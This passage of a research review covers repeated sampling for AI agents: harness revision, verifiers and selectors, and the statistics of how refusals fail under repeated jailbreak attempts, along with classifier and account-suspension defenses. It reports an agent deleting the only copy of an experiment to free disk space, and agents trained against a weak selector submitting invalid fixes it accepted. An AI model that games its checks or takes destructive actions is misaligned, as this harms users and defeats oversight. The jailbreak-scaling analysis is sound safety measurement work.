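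In one game, for example, when GPT-5.6 Terra could change only its notes, it solved one of six levels in 1,415 actions. It had misread the size of the symbols on the screen and was mostly guessing at combinations. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, each agent had 12 hours. Revising the harness raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Despite its higher average, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on two of the five games.

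These experiments compare a changing harness with a fixed one over a single long run, without testing independent attempts. Independent attempts would probably do badly, because each would have to rediscover the rules, and dividing 2,000 actions among five attempts would leave only 400 for each. But the revised harnesses apply to a single game, so the gains don't show that evolution produces a harness that works elsewhere. The gains also depend on the model having room to improve. Wang and colleagues note that the well-engineered harness they started from reportedly gets perfect scores on all 25 public games with the newer Claude Opus 5.

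*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu et al., 2026) also reports gains from tailoring a harness to each task. Other models judged Claude Opus 4.8's results on 30 invented research tasks to be better after two revisions of its harness than with its highest reasoning settings. By then the agent had attempted each task three times, but the main comparison doesn't include a matched baseline in which the same judges choose the best of three independent attempts.

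### Information the old harness never reached

Kim and colleagues describe a case where more attempts would hardly have helped. A question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, depended on a page about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched once, then searched again with a reworded version of the question, and didn't retrieve the page in any of 128 rollouts. The revised harness searched for the name it had just found, retrieved the page in 125 of 128 rollouts and answered correctly in 122.

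If the original harness had even a 2% chance of finding the page per rollout, 128 rollouts would have had a 92% chance of finding it at least once. No selector could have made up for the missing page. The revised harness stayed within the original's limits on model calls and searches, so extra compute doesn't explain its success.

This is one striking example, and the average gain in coverage was much smaller. On the hard HotpotQA questions, the original harness solved 70.7% at least once in 128 attempts, and the two revised harnesses solved between 70.7% and 73.2%. A larger model with the original harness solved 78.0%. Kim and colleagues then evolved a new harness that put more emphasis on hard questions. It succeeded more often on a single attempt, but its coverage stayed at 73.2%.

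Coverage increased more on AppWorld, where an agent uses simulated apps. On the hard tasks, coverage rose from 82.5% with the original harness to between 88.9% and 92.1% with the revised ones. As on HotpotQA, the harness affects what information the agent receives, because each action determines what the agent sees next.

When every attempt starts from the same fixed text, a better harness mostly helps the model solve more often the cases it could already solve. On LawBench, where a model has to name the criminal charges in a case, a revised harness raised accuracy on one attempt by 25 points. With 64 attempts, it raised coverage, the share of cases solved at least once, by only 3 points. The revised harness solved seven cases that the original never had, but it no longer solved four others. This resembles the pass@k crossovers that Yue and colleagues found after reinforcement learning.

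The harness that did well on LawBench also transferred badly. One of its prompts allowed several answers separated by semicolons, which suits legal cases with several charges. The harness used the same prompt for banking questions that required exactly one answer, and its coverage with 64 attempts was 11 points lower than the original harness's.

### When are independent attempts enough?

Independent attempts are usually enough if the agent already solves a task some of the time and the user can recognize a success. When the success rate is low, doubling it is worth about as much as making twice as many attempts. If a new harness raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, one attempt with it barely beats two attempts with the old harness, which have a 19% chance of at least one success.

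A better harness can still be worthwhile if developers reuse it often. The search on Terminal-Bench used five rounds of 89 tasks, or 445 attempts. A harness that saved one attempt per task would recoup those attempts after 445 new tasks. It would also help with repeated sampling. If it raised the success rate per attempt from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds would rise from 65% to 89%.

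Feedback is worth adding when a failed attempt produces information the next one can use, such as an error message, a failed test or a partial score. The simplest way is to show the agent its last attempt or its best one so far. A more elaborate evolution system should have to beat both this simple version and independent sampling.

If many attempts at a task all fail, a developer should read the failed attempts before paying for more. An agent that never opened the right document or lacked a necessary tool needs a different harness. If the agent had the information it needed but reasoned badly, a larger model or more reasoning effort is more likely to help. On the hardest tasks that Kim and colleagues tested, those two changes raised single-attempt success more than a new harness did.

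## How does an agent pick the right attempt without an answer key?

Repeated attempts are useful only if the agent can recognize a successful one. On the math problems in Brown and colleagues' 2024 tests, the accuracy of the selected answers was more than fifty percentage points below coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

Current agents show the same gap, though a narrower one. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran agents ten times on each task in five benchmarks of office work, such as writing reports and filling in spreadsheets. The same model then chose among its own attempts without seeing reference answers or grading criteria. The table gives the average score over the five benchmarks.

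| How the final attempt is chosen | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| The model reads all ten and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| The model can also inspect the task's files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Oracle | 62.7 | 63.1 |

A model that only reads the ten attempts closes less than a tenth of the gap between a single attempt and the oracle. VeriHarness, which makes the model check specific claims against the task's files, closes just under a third. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller than measured, because three of the five benchmarks grade the work against a rubric, and an oracle that always takes the highest grade also benefits from grading errors.

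Zhang and colleagues spent more than $100,000 generating about 26,000 attempts, or about $4 each. Nine extra attempts per task therefore cost about $35, not counting verification, for a gain of about 4 points.

### How false acceptances limit accuracy

Suppose an agent keeps trying until a verifier accepts an attempt. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt (the true-positive rate), and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one (the false-positive rate). Of all attempts, a share pt are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. An accepted attempt is therefore correct with probability

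pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If it succeeds 2% of the time, the share falls to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or 16%. The verifier is equally good in both cases, but the harder task produces many more wrong attempts that it could accept.

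The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. As Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), more attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, but not the accuracy of what it accepts. The next table shows the effect for the same verifier, assuming the agent gives up if the verifier rejects every attempt.

| Attempts allowed | p = 20%: at least one correct | p = 20%: correct one returned | p = 2%: at least one correct | p = 2%: correct one returned |
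|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18.0% | 2% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 89% | 65.8% | 18% | 11.0% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 69.2% | 64% | 15.5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69.2% | 87% | 15.5% |

On the harder task, coverage rises from 64% at 50 attempts to 87% at 100, but the user gains nothing. For 90% of accepted attempts on this task to be correct, the developer would have to reduce the false-positive rate from 10% to 0.2%.

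A verifier affects the accuracy of accepted attempts only through the ratio of t, the share of correct attempts it accepts, to f, the share of wrong attempts it accepts. A verifier that rejects half of the correct attempts can still be a good selector if it rarely accepts a wrong one, because the agent can try again. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked several models to judge 600 software engineering runs, about half of which had failed. Their results imply that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 83% of the correct runs and 68% of the failed ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 45% and 18%. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, an accepted attempt would be correct 23% of the time with Opus 4.6 and 39% with GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 rejects more than half of the correct runs.

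A second verifier helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Requiring two independent verifiers, each with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, to accept an attempt would raise the accuracy on the harder task from 16% to 62%. In practice, language models tend to accept the same plausible but wrong attempts, so the improvement is smaller.

### A judge that doesn't help at all

If the judge is weak enough, choosing from ten attempts is no better than making one. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 203 attempts by agents at 14 tasks, in fields such as finance, robotics and media production. The judges saw the instructions, the agent's actions and written guidance available to the agent, but not how the benchmark had scored the attempt.

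As a judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 47% of the successful attempts and 51% of the failed ones, so the attempts it accepted were slightly worse than average. Han and colleagues drew ten attempts per task and chose at random among those GPT-5.2 accepted. The chosen attempt succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 22.9% for a single attempt. Over the 112 selections they made, that gap amounts to less than one success, so using the judge gave no benefit and did no measurable harm.

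A majority vote among three leading models reached 31.3%, but had done better with five attempts than with ten. The vote was also slightly less accurate than the best of the three models at judging individual attempts, which suggests that the models' mistakes overlapped.

Han and colleagues got better results from an agent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to the files an attempt produced. They gave it a written procedure for planning its inspection and recording the evidence, then revised the procedure based on the judge's past mistakes.

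| Agent judge | Failed attempts accepted, out of 156 | Success after selecting from ten |
|---|---|---|
| No written procedure | 105 | 33.9% |
| Revised procedure | 71 | 45.5% |

The first version of the procedure reached only 30.4%, so written instructions don't automatically help. Even with the revised version, only 32% of the accepted attempts were successful. The 45.5% figure is higher because it weights every task equally, including tasks on which the judge made few mistakes.

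This test is small and may not be fully independent. Han and colleagues say they developed the procedure on separate tasks. But they describe the 36 cases they used to choose between versions as covering "all 14 task families", and the test set also has 14 tasks.

### Selectors trained for the job

Three other selectors from 2026 rely on training. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict the results of running a program's tests. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier, on runs in which people had marked the mistakes. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) trained a selector for agents that search for information.

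| Selector | Benchmark | Attempts per task | Baseline | With the selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-World | SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 8 | 55.0%, one attempt | 68.2% |
| Scout | Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 5 | 81.8%, one attempt | 90.2% |
| Scout | SWE-bench Verified | About 3 | 75.6%, one attempt | 78.0% |
| Scout | BixBench, biological data analysis | 16 | 50.1%, one attempt | 53.2% |
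| TRACE | Three sets of long web searches | 16 | 75.5%, majority vote | 78.6% |

We can't rank the selectors from these rows, because each selector chose from a different pool of attempts. An agent that solves 55% of issues also leaves more room for improvement than one that solves 76%.

SWE-World has the largest gain, but its selector has an answer key. The selector is given the reference fix and the benchmark's own tests, so simulating the tests only saves the work of running them. Two older verifiers that judged the agent's run directly reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts, almost nine points below SWE-World. Because SWE-World's selector had the fix and the tests, this gap doesn't show that simulating tests is a better method when the tests are unknown.

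SWE-bench Verified is also a flawed measure. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI (2026) also rates the benchmark as flawed in *SWE-bench Verified*. A selector loses credit when it picks a correct fix that a faulty test rejects. SWE-World's selector can partly avoid this because it is given the tests and can predict their mistakes.

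Scout's gain on Terminal-Bench is seven or eight of the 89 tasks. On the same attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% as the selector, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 80.9%, slightly less than a single attempt. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the baseline there is Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.5 Flash alone solved 76.8%, and Scout's gain over that is 1.2 points, or six issues. Scout was also trained on runs from the same two families of benchmarks. It was not trained on BixBench runs, so its gain of about three points there is better evidence that its skill transfers. The paper is still a draft, and the numbers may change.

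TRACE improves on majority voting by using what each attempt found. It links attempts that retrieved the same passage or opened the same document, then scores each answer using evidence from the attempt that produced it and from related attempts. Its inputs include the number of attempts that gave the same answer, so it can still choose the majority answer when agreement is the best guide. On a set of simpler search questions, TRACE with 8 attempts came within 0.4 points of a majority vote over 64. It also scored slightly higher than a 32-billion-parameter model that read the attempts and wrote a new answer (45.2% compared with 43.9%), and it processed questions at least ten times as fast.

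### What keeps a verifier improving as attempts increase?

A verifier that only accepts or rejects attempts puts a fixed limit on accuracy, but with graded scores, accuracy can keep improving as attempts are added. More attempts let the agent choose from a higher range of scores, which is like using a stricter verifier. This works only while the highest scores are also the most reliable, which stops being true when a reward model is overoptimized. On SWE-bench Verified, the SWE-World selector improved with every added attempt up to eight. Of the two older verifiers, one stopped improving at about five attempts and the other fluctuated after three.

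A selector is more accurate when it works through the evidence before giving a verdict. Sun and colleagues trained two versions of their selector on the same number of examples. One gave its verdict directly, and the other first wrote out how the code would behave under each test. The written reasoning raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. Both versions saw the same fix and tests, so the gain doesn't come from extra information. When Sun and colleagues used the version without reasoning as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the selector wrongly accepted.

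Checking the work itself is better still, because it adds information that the text of an attempt doesn't contain. An agent can recalculate a total, open a cited document or run the program. In the office tasks, about half of VeriHarness's gain came from letting the model inspect the files, and the rest came from telling it what to inspect.

VeriHarness compares the attempts to decide what to inspect. Suppose two of three attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and the third gives 120 million. One part of the system investigates the disagreement and finds that the 100 million came from a draft, which a later report replaced. Another part looks for mistakes that all three attempts share and finds that the figures are in euros. A majority vote would have returned 100 million dollars instead of the correct 120 million euros.

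Zhang and colleagues graded individual claims in ten attempts by Opus 4.8 at tasks from banking, law and consulting. When the attempts disagreed on a value, at least one gave the correct value 74% of the time, but the most common value was correct 47% of the time. When all ten agreed, they were wrong 34% of the time.

No selection rule can correct a mistake that every attempt contains. When all ten attempts gave the same answer, selection scored only 0.6 points above the average attempt, compared with 6.1 points when they disagreed. To go further, the system has to edit the chosen attempt using the evidence it found. This raised the Opus average from 53.7 to 56.1 with only one editing pass, though it did not beat the oracle's score on any of the five benchmarks. Many shared mistakes remained, and in about 70% of them the model had confirmed a correct intermediate result but missed an error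 in a later step.

Examples of where runs went wrong can teach a verifier what to look for. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct in over 80% of failed software and command-line runs, so a judge that looks mainly at the last step will miss most failures. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in only 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed command-line runs.

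Scout learns to label every step as correct or incorrect. For failed runs, most of its training reward depends on the share of correct steps it labels correctly multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labels correctly. A verifier that called every step correct would score zero on this product, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 0.5 without it finding any mistakes. Scout's results fit the idea that learning to locate mistakes helps with selection, but Rahman and colleagues don't compare Scout with a verifier trained on the same runs with only pass or fail labels.

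### Full attempts or single steps?

An agent can also compare options before each action, instead of completing several attempts and choosing at the end. This avoids spending compute to finish attempts that went wrong early. But it requires many more decisions, and a poor verifier can introduce a mistake at any of them.

*SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compares alternative actions at only a few steps. A small trained model scores each action the agent proposes. The agent goes ahead if the score is high; otherwise, it proposes alternatives and takes the one with the highest score. The next table compares this with other approaches on SWE-bench Verified, with costs relative to a single ordinary attempt.

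| Method | MiniMax-M2.7, solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Three attempts, the model picks one | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Three attempts, oracle | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |
| Untrained small verifier at every step | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Trained small verifier at selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

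The selective method compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. With both models, it solved about eight or nine more issues out of 500 than a single attempt. Results varied by around one point between runs, so these gains are modest evidence that the method helps. The method also uses more computation than the table shows, because Zou and colleagues don't count the small verifier's computation, even though it scores every proposed action. For MiniMax, they chose the score threshold using 202 of the same 500 issues. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because they used a fixed threshold without tuning it separately.

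Full attempts can solve more issues than the selective method, but only with a good selector. With MiniMax, a selector would have to close about 26% of the gap between one attempt and the oracle to match the selective method, at roughly three times the cost. When the model chose among three attempts itself, it closed 6%. VeriHarness closed just under a third of the gap on office tasks, and a selector that good might justify the extra attempts. Full attempts are the better choice for a user who can run reliable tests, since three of them would solve up to 82% of the issues.

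An agent can also combine the two approaches by using the small verifier within each of several attempts. Zou and colleagues don't test this. Combining them would probably improve each attempt, but it could also make the attempts more alike and leave the final selector less variety to choose from.

Choosing between single steps also helps when actions are hard to undo. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it found, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the solved runs they studied included an irreversible, destructive action. A selector that is given only the finished work can't detect this, and even one that is given the whole run can't restore the data unless each attempt worked on a separate copy. A verifier that checks each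 action before it runs could prevent the loss, but it would have to recognize harm as well as lack of progress, and Zou and colleagues trained theirs to judge progress.

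## Why do refusals weaken under repeated attempts, and how can the risk be measured?

Someone trying to get past a model's refusals needs only one success because, unlike most agents, they can easily tell which attempt worked. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues found that the chance of getting past refusals rose with the number of varied attempts.

A refusal fails when the model gives a harmful answer to a request it should have refused. If this happens with probability p on each attempt, the pass@k formula gives the chance of at least one failure in N independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance grows with N because a rare response has more chances to occur, even though the model stays the same. If p is 1 in 1,000, the model has a 90% chance of completing a test of 100 attempts without a failure, but a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

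### Why the average failure rate misleads

Failure rates differ greatly between requests. Suppose half the requests in a test set fail on 1% of attempts and the other half on 0.001%. The table shows the share of requests that fail at least once and the share a developer would forecast by putting the average rate, about 0.5%, into the formula.

| Attempts per request | Requests at 1% | Requests at 0.001% | All requests | Forecast from the average rate |
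|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% | 32% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% | over 99.9% |

The forecast is too high because further failures on a request that has already failed don't add to the count. This holds for any mix of rates.

The average failure rate can also hide how many prompts sometimes produce unsafe responses. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares shallow testing, which uses few samples per prompt, with deeper testing on the safety benchmark *AIRBench*. With more samples per prompt, the number of prompts on which a small Gemma model had failed at least once rose from 84 to 290, while the share of unsafe responses stayed at 0.63%. A small Qwen model had no failures in its first five samples on 4,923 prompts, but later failed on 790 of them (16%).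 *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also finds that shallow tests substantially underestimate the risk, even with conservative sampling settings.

### Where the power law comes from

For a single request, the chance that every attempt meets a refusal is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. The average over many requests shrinks much more slowly. If failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests that still hold after N attempts is

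∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1), integrating from 0 to 1

After 9 attempts at each request, the model has refused every attempt for 10% of requests, and after 99 attempts this share is 1%. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share to about a tenth of its previous value, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.5, it would fall to about a third.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that the exponent depends on how many requests have very low failure rates. The requests still refused after N attempts are mostly those with failure rates below about 1/N. If the density of failure rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of requests with rates below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b), so the exponent is b. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies a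 density of this form near zero.

The data covered 159 harmful requests and several leading models of the time, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. For each request, the chance that a model would refuse every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across requests followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its average fell faster than any power law. It had complied with every request at least once within the sampling budget, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the decline.

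The exponent therefore depends on the test set as well as the model. Adding a few requests that the model almost never answers would lower the exponent, so exponents are comparable only between models tested on the same requests.

### A fixed exponent or a drifting one?

Papers from 2026 disagree about whether the power law holds as N grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that failure rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for values between 0 and 1. Its parameter α determines how many rates lie near zero, and for large N the power law's exponent is fixed at α.

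*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) instead assumes that failure rates are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Extremely low rates are then rarer than under any power law, so the exponent keeps rising with N. On 400 requests to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000 with one automated judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 with a stricter one.

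In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) derive a power law that turns exponential if even the safest requests keep some minimum failure rate. Biroli argues that the size of the test set can produce the same change. Once the model has failed on nearly every request, the average depends on the most resistant one, and the chance that the model keeps refusing it falls exponentially with more attempts. A larger test set would delay the change.

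A rising exponent isn't conclusive by itself, because the exponent also rises under a Beta distribution until it levels off at α for large N. Checking forecasts against results outside the fitted data is a better test.

The choice of forecasting model matters most for the few requests that the language model still refuses. Suppose it still refuses 10% of requests after 1,000 attempts. With a fixed exponent of 0.5, it would still refuse 1% after 100,000 attempts. If the exponent instead rose steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over that range, it would refuse only 0.4%. In both forecasts the language model fails on at least 99% of requests, but with the rising exponent, a developer who relies on the remaining refusals would have fewer than half as many as the fixed exponent predicts.

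### How well do small samples predict large ones?

The simplest way to forecast the risk is to estimate each request's failure rate from a few trials and put it into the formula. A request with no failures in 100 trials gets an estimated rate of zero, which implies it will never fail, so the forecast is too low. Using a single average rate for all requests makes the forecast too high.

Another common method is to fit a straight line to the first results on logarithmic axes and extend it to larger N. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that the early trend may not last. Suppose the share of requests still refused after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2. The first term shrinks faster, so the second dominates at large N. A line through the results for 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.05% of requests will still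 be refused after 10,000, but the actual share is 1.6%. Ordinary line fitting also ignores that the results at different N come from the same samples and differ in precision.

Kazdan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both fit a Beta distribution to the failure counts of all requests at once. A request with no failures then counts as evidence of a low rate, not of a zero rate. Feng and colleagues extend the result from n trials to N attempts with

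share holding at N = share holding at n × (n/N)^α

If 40% of requests hold after 100 trials and α is 0.4, the forecast is that 16% will hold after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 trials per request to predict the share of requests for which refusal would fail within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simplest method. The test covered 159 requests, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. The forecast extended the number of attempts only tenfold, and half of the twelve true rates were above 97%, so those forecasts could not have been much too high. The largest error was an underestimate of 6 points.

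Biroli tested forecasts over a wider range, from 100 varied attempts to 10,000, on two Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The log-normal forecast of the share of requests still refused was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models. The Beta forecast was off by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one. With stricter labels, the log-normal forecast's error was at most about 7%, while the Beta forecast was still off by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

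This favors a drifting exponent, but only for small open models. On a second set of 200 requests, tested with up to 1,950 attempts, the methods were almost equally accurate under the stricter labels. The long-range forecasts also required 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the 10,000 attempts they predicted. Biroli fitted the log-normal model to 300 responses for each of the 100 varied attempts.

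Developers can make better use of a limited number of trials by concentrating on resistant requests. Kazdan and colleagues give the next trial to the request that looks hardest and has had the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they derive that the ideal number of trials for each request is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2N−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2N). To forecast 1,000 attempts, a developer should therefore concentrate on requests that the model fails to refuse about 0.05% of the time. Their clearest evidence for this strategy comes from simulated data.

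The wording of a request also helps predict failures. In the AIRBench test of the Qwen model, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* ranks the prompts with no failures yet by a risk score based on their text. Of the top tenth, 41% failed later, compared with 16% of all such prompts.

All these methods assume that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attempts that use information from earlier ones, so their forecasts could understate the risk from someone who adapts their attempts.

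### What does a test without failures prove?

A model that fails to refuse a request 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of refusing it in all of 1,000 trials. A test of 1,000 trials with no failures is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 attempts is about 95%.

A test of n trials with no failures rules out failure rates above about 3/n. To show that the risk over 1,000 attempts is at most 1%, a developer has to show that the failure rate per attempt is below about 0.001%, which takes around 300,000 trials without a failure. This applies to one request. Pooling trials from many requests limits only their average failure rate, so a few requests could still have higher rates.

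The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts, as a verifier's false acceptances do. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, a model that never gives a harmful response has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Biroli checked 500 of the Qwen responses by hand and found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge, Granite, were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter HarmBench judge. The errors were worst on the most resistant requests, which matter most for forecasts at large N. For the 20 most resistant requests, only 2 of the 97 checked responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses to these requests. At that rate, a perfectly safe model would have a 76% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 attempts.

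A stricter judge flags fewer harmless responses but misses more harmful ones. Of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench 30%. Biroli also found that 3 of 96 responses that both judges had passed were harmful. Both judges had passed about 3.8 million responses, so if the same share of those, about 3%, were harmful, they missed around 120,000, several times as many as they caught. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a response can be harmful even when both judges pass it.

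The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of forecasting method. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that drew a harmful response within 1,000 attempts was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to the other. That gap is about six times their average forecasting error. A forecast can therefore match a judge's verdicts and still give the wrong rate of harm.

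### Rare failures among many different queries

A deployed model also receives a huge number of different queries, many of them only once. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely the worst query is to produce an unwanted behavior. They estimate this probability, p, for each test query and extrapolate from the ten highest values. The method assumes that −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

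Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. Then −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 3.1 for 10,000 queries, a probability of about 5%, and dividing once more gives 2.0 for 100,000 queries, a probability of about 13%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the total risk across all queries were less accurate. With 1,000 test queries, they were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with a factor of about 300 for a simpler statistical model.

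Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating this takes little compute. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst query's probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues didn't test users who adapt, or deployments where the kinds of query differ from those in the evaluation.

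*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a way to learn more from the observed failures of fine-tuned models. It treats the failure rate as a function of a setting, α, and uses failed responses collected at one value of α. The slope of the log failure rate at that value is the average rate at which the log probabilities of those responses change with α. A developer could use the slope to estimate the failure rate at nearby values of α where failures are too rare to count.

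### Defenses that act across attempts

A developer who hosts the model can check its answers, limit the number of attempts and watch for accounts that keep trying. The studies above don't measure how well these defenses work on a live service, so the following examples use invented rates.

An output classifier checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks harmful ones. An account monitor flags suspicious requests, and the developer suspends an account after a set number of flags. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts, the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, the monitor independently flags half of all harmful requests, and the developer suspends the account at the fifth flag. The table gives the chance that a harmful answer reaches the user.

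| Defense | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Output classifier | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| Account suspension | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The classifier lowers the failure rate per attempt to 0.05%, so an attacker needs 20 times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Suspension stops an attacker after ten attempts on average, so planning more doesn't help.

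These figures assume that the classifier misses harmful answers at random. If it instead catches every harmful answer to 95% of requests and none to the other 5%, it still misses 5% overall, but repeating a request from the 95% never gets a harmful answer through. Developers should therefore test a classifier repeatedly on the same requests as well as on a wide range of them.

Even when a classifier is very accurate, most of the answers it blocks can be harmless. If a service produces 10 million harmless answers a day and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, it blocks 10,000 harmless answers. If the service also produces 1,000 harmful answers a day and the classifier blocks 950 of them, 91% of all blocked answers are harmless.

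With the classifier in place and a rate limit of 100 attempts a day, the risk is 5% on the first day but reaches 78% after 30 days. The limit mainly gives the developer time to notice the attempts. It also blocks harmless users who send many requests. Limiting refused requests instead would affect fewer of these users, and someone whose attempts fail 99% of the time would still accumulate refusals quickly.

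**Account suspension.** False flags add up over a harmless user's requests, just as the model's failures add up over repeated attempts. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, a user who sends 100 requests has a 0.3% chance of reaching five flags, and a user who sends 1,000 has a 97% chance. Counting only flags from the latest 100 requests would greatly reduce wrongful suspensions but make slow, persistent attempts harder to detect.

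Raising the threshold from five flags to ten would make suspension within 100 requests extremely unlikely for a typical harmless user, but it would also increase the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 18%. It would be little help to a toxicologist or security researcher whose legitimate work looks suspicious. If the monitor flags 20% of that person's requests, 100 requests would produce about 20 flags, so either threshold would almost certainly lead to suspension unless someone reviews the account first.

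Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also track the highest failure probability among live queries and forecast how long a deployment can continue at low risk. Unlike a fixed test set, live data would reflect changes in what users ask, but Jones and colleagues haven't tested this kind of monitoring.
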